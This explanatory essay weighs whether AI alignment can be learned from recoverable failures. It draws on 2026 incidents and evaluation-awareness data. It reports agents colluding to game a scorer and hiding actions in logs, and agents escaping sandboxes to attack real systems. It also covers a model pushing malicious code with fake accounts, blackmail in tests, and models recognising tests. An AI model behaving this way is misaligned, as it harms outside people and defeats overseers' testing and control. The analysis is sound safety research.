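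Engineers sometimes succeed with machines they can't repair after launch, such as space probes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this takes a strong theory of how the machine works, and that AI researchers don't have one.

### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky had explicitly allowed for some learning, so they disagree about how useful that learning will be.

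Christiano thinks experience with recoverable failures will be very useful, because researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study deception before any system is dangerous. In his view, the problems that come after deception hardly matter unless researchers solve it, and once they do, they can observe those problems and work on them. He also expects developers to keep training systems as they gradually become more capable, so good behaviour would never have to carry over across one enormous increase in capability.

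Suppose developers have to solve ten independent problems. Five appear in weaker systems, where trial and error gives a 99 per cent chance of solving each one. The other five appear only in a system that could take control, and developers have an 80 per cent chance of solving each of those first time. Their chance of solving all ten is then about 31 per cent. Making sure of the first five would raise that only to 33 per cent. But if researchers could create the other five problems early, and so raise the chance of solving each one to 98 per cent, the overall chance would be 86 per cent.

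Yudkowsky doubts that recoverable failures in weaker AI systems can prepare people for an irreversible one. People would have to foresee all the important problems, create them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still worked in stronger ones. Gradual progress does not fully answer his argument, because nobody can check in advance that the solutions will still work, and however small the steps are, at some point the systems become able to take control.

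Christiano was optimistic about research but not about institutions. He wrote that people usually fix technical problems because failures force them to. But he thought companies could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they might ignore the problem until it was too late. In 2019 he thought humanity was about as likely as not to deal with such a problem successfully, and the Covid-19 pandemic made him less confident.

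In November 2026, Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is consistent with his earlier reply, because researchers can see models gaming their scores today and learn from it, but companies may still fail to fix the problem in time.

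### Whether institutions will provide the time

Other researchers expect society to have longer to adapt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of a drug that still needs years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

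Kapoor and colleagues favour many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience the most neglected and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on every model being well aligned. They also criticise people who treat slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe, though they agree that a slower pace can provide valuable time.

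Resilience usually helps people recover after a failure, but it could also keep an AI failure from becoming irreversible. Whether an AI system can take control depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. If computer networks were harder to attack and people could run essential services without AI, a system would need to be more capable before it could take over. People would then face the first such system later, with more recoverable failures to learn from beforehand.

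But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that come through adoption. A system could cause serious trouble inside the company that built it, before any hospital or bank had decided whether to use it. AI may also speed up its own development. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) cites an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, that AI has made AI research and development at Anthropic, a leading developer, about 1.9 times as fast. Kapoor and colleagues found that leading AI agents were weak at more open-ended work, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers the agents had produced. Even if AI can't do a whole research project alone, it could still shorten the time available for correcting mistakes.

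### The failures of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI over a total of six days to investigate how the agents had behaved, according to the text of their report on beSpacific (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

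The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They mistakenly believed the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. Agents also tried to disguise their actions in the records, but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has lost control of tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had mistakenly set up the tests with access to the real internet.

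In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in July. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the institute's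 43 test runs.

These recoverable failures are some evidence for Christiano's view, because the systems' faults became visible while people could still correct them. A system that hid every bad tendency until it could take control would have left no such evidence. But these agents mostly pursued better scores, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about a system that pursued power.

These incidents also show how incomplete a record of failures can be. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four cybersecurity incidents. It found the fourth, which dated from January, while assembling transcripts for METR in August. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious. The investigation at OpenAI mainly covered one week, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since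 May. If OpenAI had made changes in response to those earlier boards in time, the break-in might not have happened.

### What people changed afterwards

OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and published a report of its own. Greenblatt and his colleagues did not assess whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, because their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would place assessors inside the company. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

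According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company built a program that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the program detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent internal tests for similar problems. It found that models had made use of sandboxes that staff had set up wrongly, though none of these cases had compromised an outside system. After the website incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

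UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

These changes are sensible, and people made them within months, but most of them restrict what a badly behaved model can reach without changing how it behaves. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers locked systems down quickly but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to record incidents systematically and investigate what caused the worst ones. That would bring AI closer to aviation's system of incident reports.

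### Faults that became rarer

There is also evidence that developers can change the behaviour itself. Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security. Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, did so in 3.3 per cent.

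A fall to about a thirteenth in a few months is impressive and is the kind of correction optimists expect. But a rate of 3.1 per cent could still cause trouble in a large group of agents. If 1,200 agents faced such a scenario, about 37 would be expected to use something from outside the sandbox, and one agent's discovery could help the rest. The rate in ordinary work is probably much lower, since the test was designed to make misbehaviour easy.

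Correcting one fault also does not prevent others. In earlier experiments with fictional scenarios, Anthropic found that leading models would commit blackmail and corporate espionage. It has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but its later case studies describe other failures, including agents that altered records or hid changes to code. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that fixing the known problems is not enough, but it also fits Christiano's reply, because researchers found the new failures before they caused a catastrophe.

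### When a model suspects a test

A good test result is less reassuring if the model behaved well because it suspected a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the same figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

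Anthropic used a stricter measure. Its researchers checked the model's internal signals for indications that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. They found such indications in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

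The gap between 43 and 96 per cent matters a great deal. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 39 per cent of the tests it does not recognise, as often as Mythos 5 did in the weakened sandbox, and never misbehaves in a test that it recognises. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is

0.39 × share of tests that it does not recognise

The table shows how such a model would do, if the tests are independent.

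| Share of tests the model recognises | Rate of misbehaviour in tests | Chance of 10 clean tests | Chance of 100 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39% | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 43% | 22% | 8% | practically zero |
| 96% | 1.6% | 85% | 21% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If Anthropic's 43 per cent is the right measure, suspicion of being tested could explain a fall from 39 to 22 per cent, but not one to 3.1 per cent, so training must account for most of the improvement. If the 96 per cent is the right measure, suspicion could explain all of it. The higher figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. However, neither figure comes from the sandbox test, so they can't establish how much of the improvement was real.

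A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens the evidence from a clean record. A trustworthy model, one that behaved well everywhere, would always pass ten tests. If the imaginary model recognised none of the tests, ten clean results would favour the trustworthy model by about 140 to 1. If it recognised 96 per cent of them, the ratio would be only 1.2 to 1. If it recognised all of them, no number of clean results would distinguish the two models.

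XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in versions of the July incident, but disagree about whether later models did better because their training had improved or because those models suspected they were being tested.

Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the July incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. If it believed this, it might treat people better when it knew they were real. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers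 found similar results in models from other developers, and they recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Better monitoring could help, since people would not have to rely only on how a model behaves in tests. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. They may well be right about this model, because a poorly understood system can still be unable to take control.

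Records of ordinary use would avoid some of the problems with tests, though a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones may also mistake real work for a test. These records would be strong evidence about faults that appear in everyday tasks. But today's models have no realistic chance of taking control in ordinary use, so even years of good behaviour would not directly show what a model would do if it had that chance.
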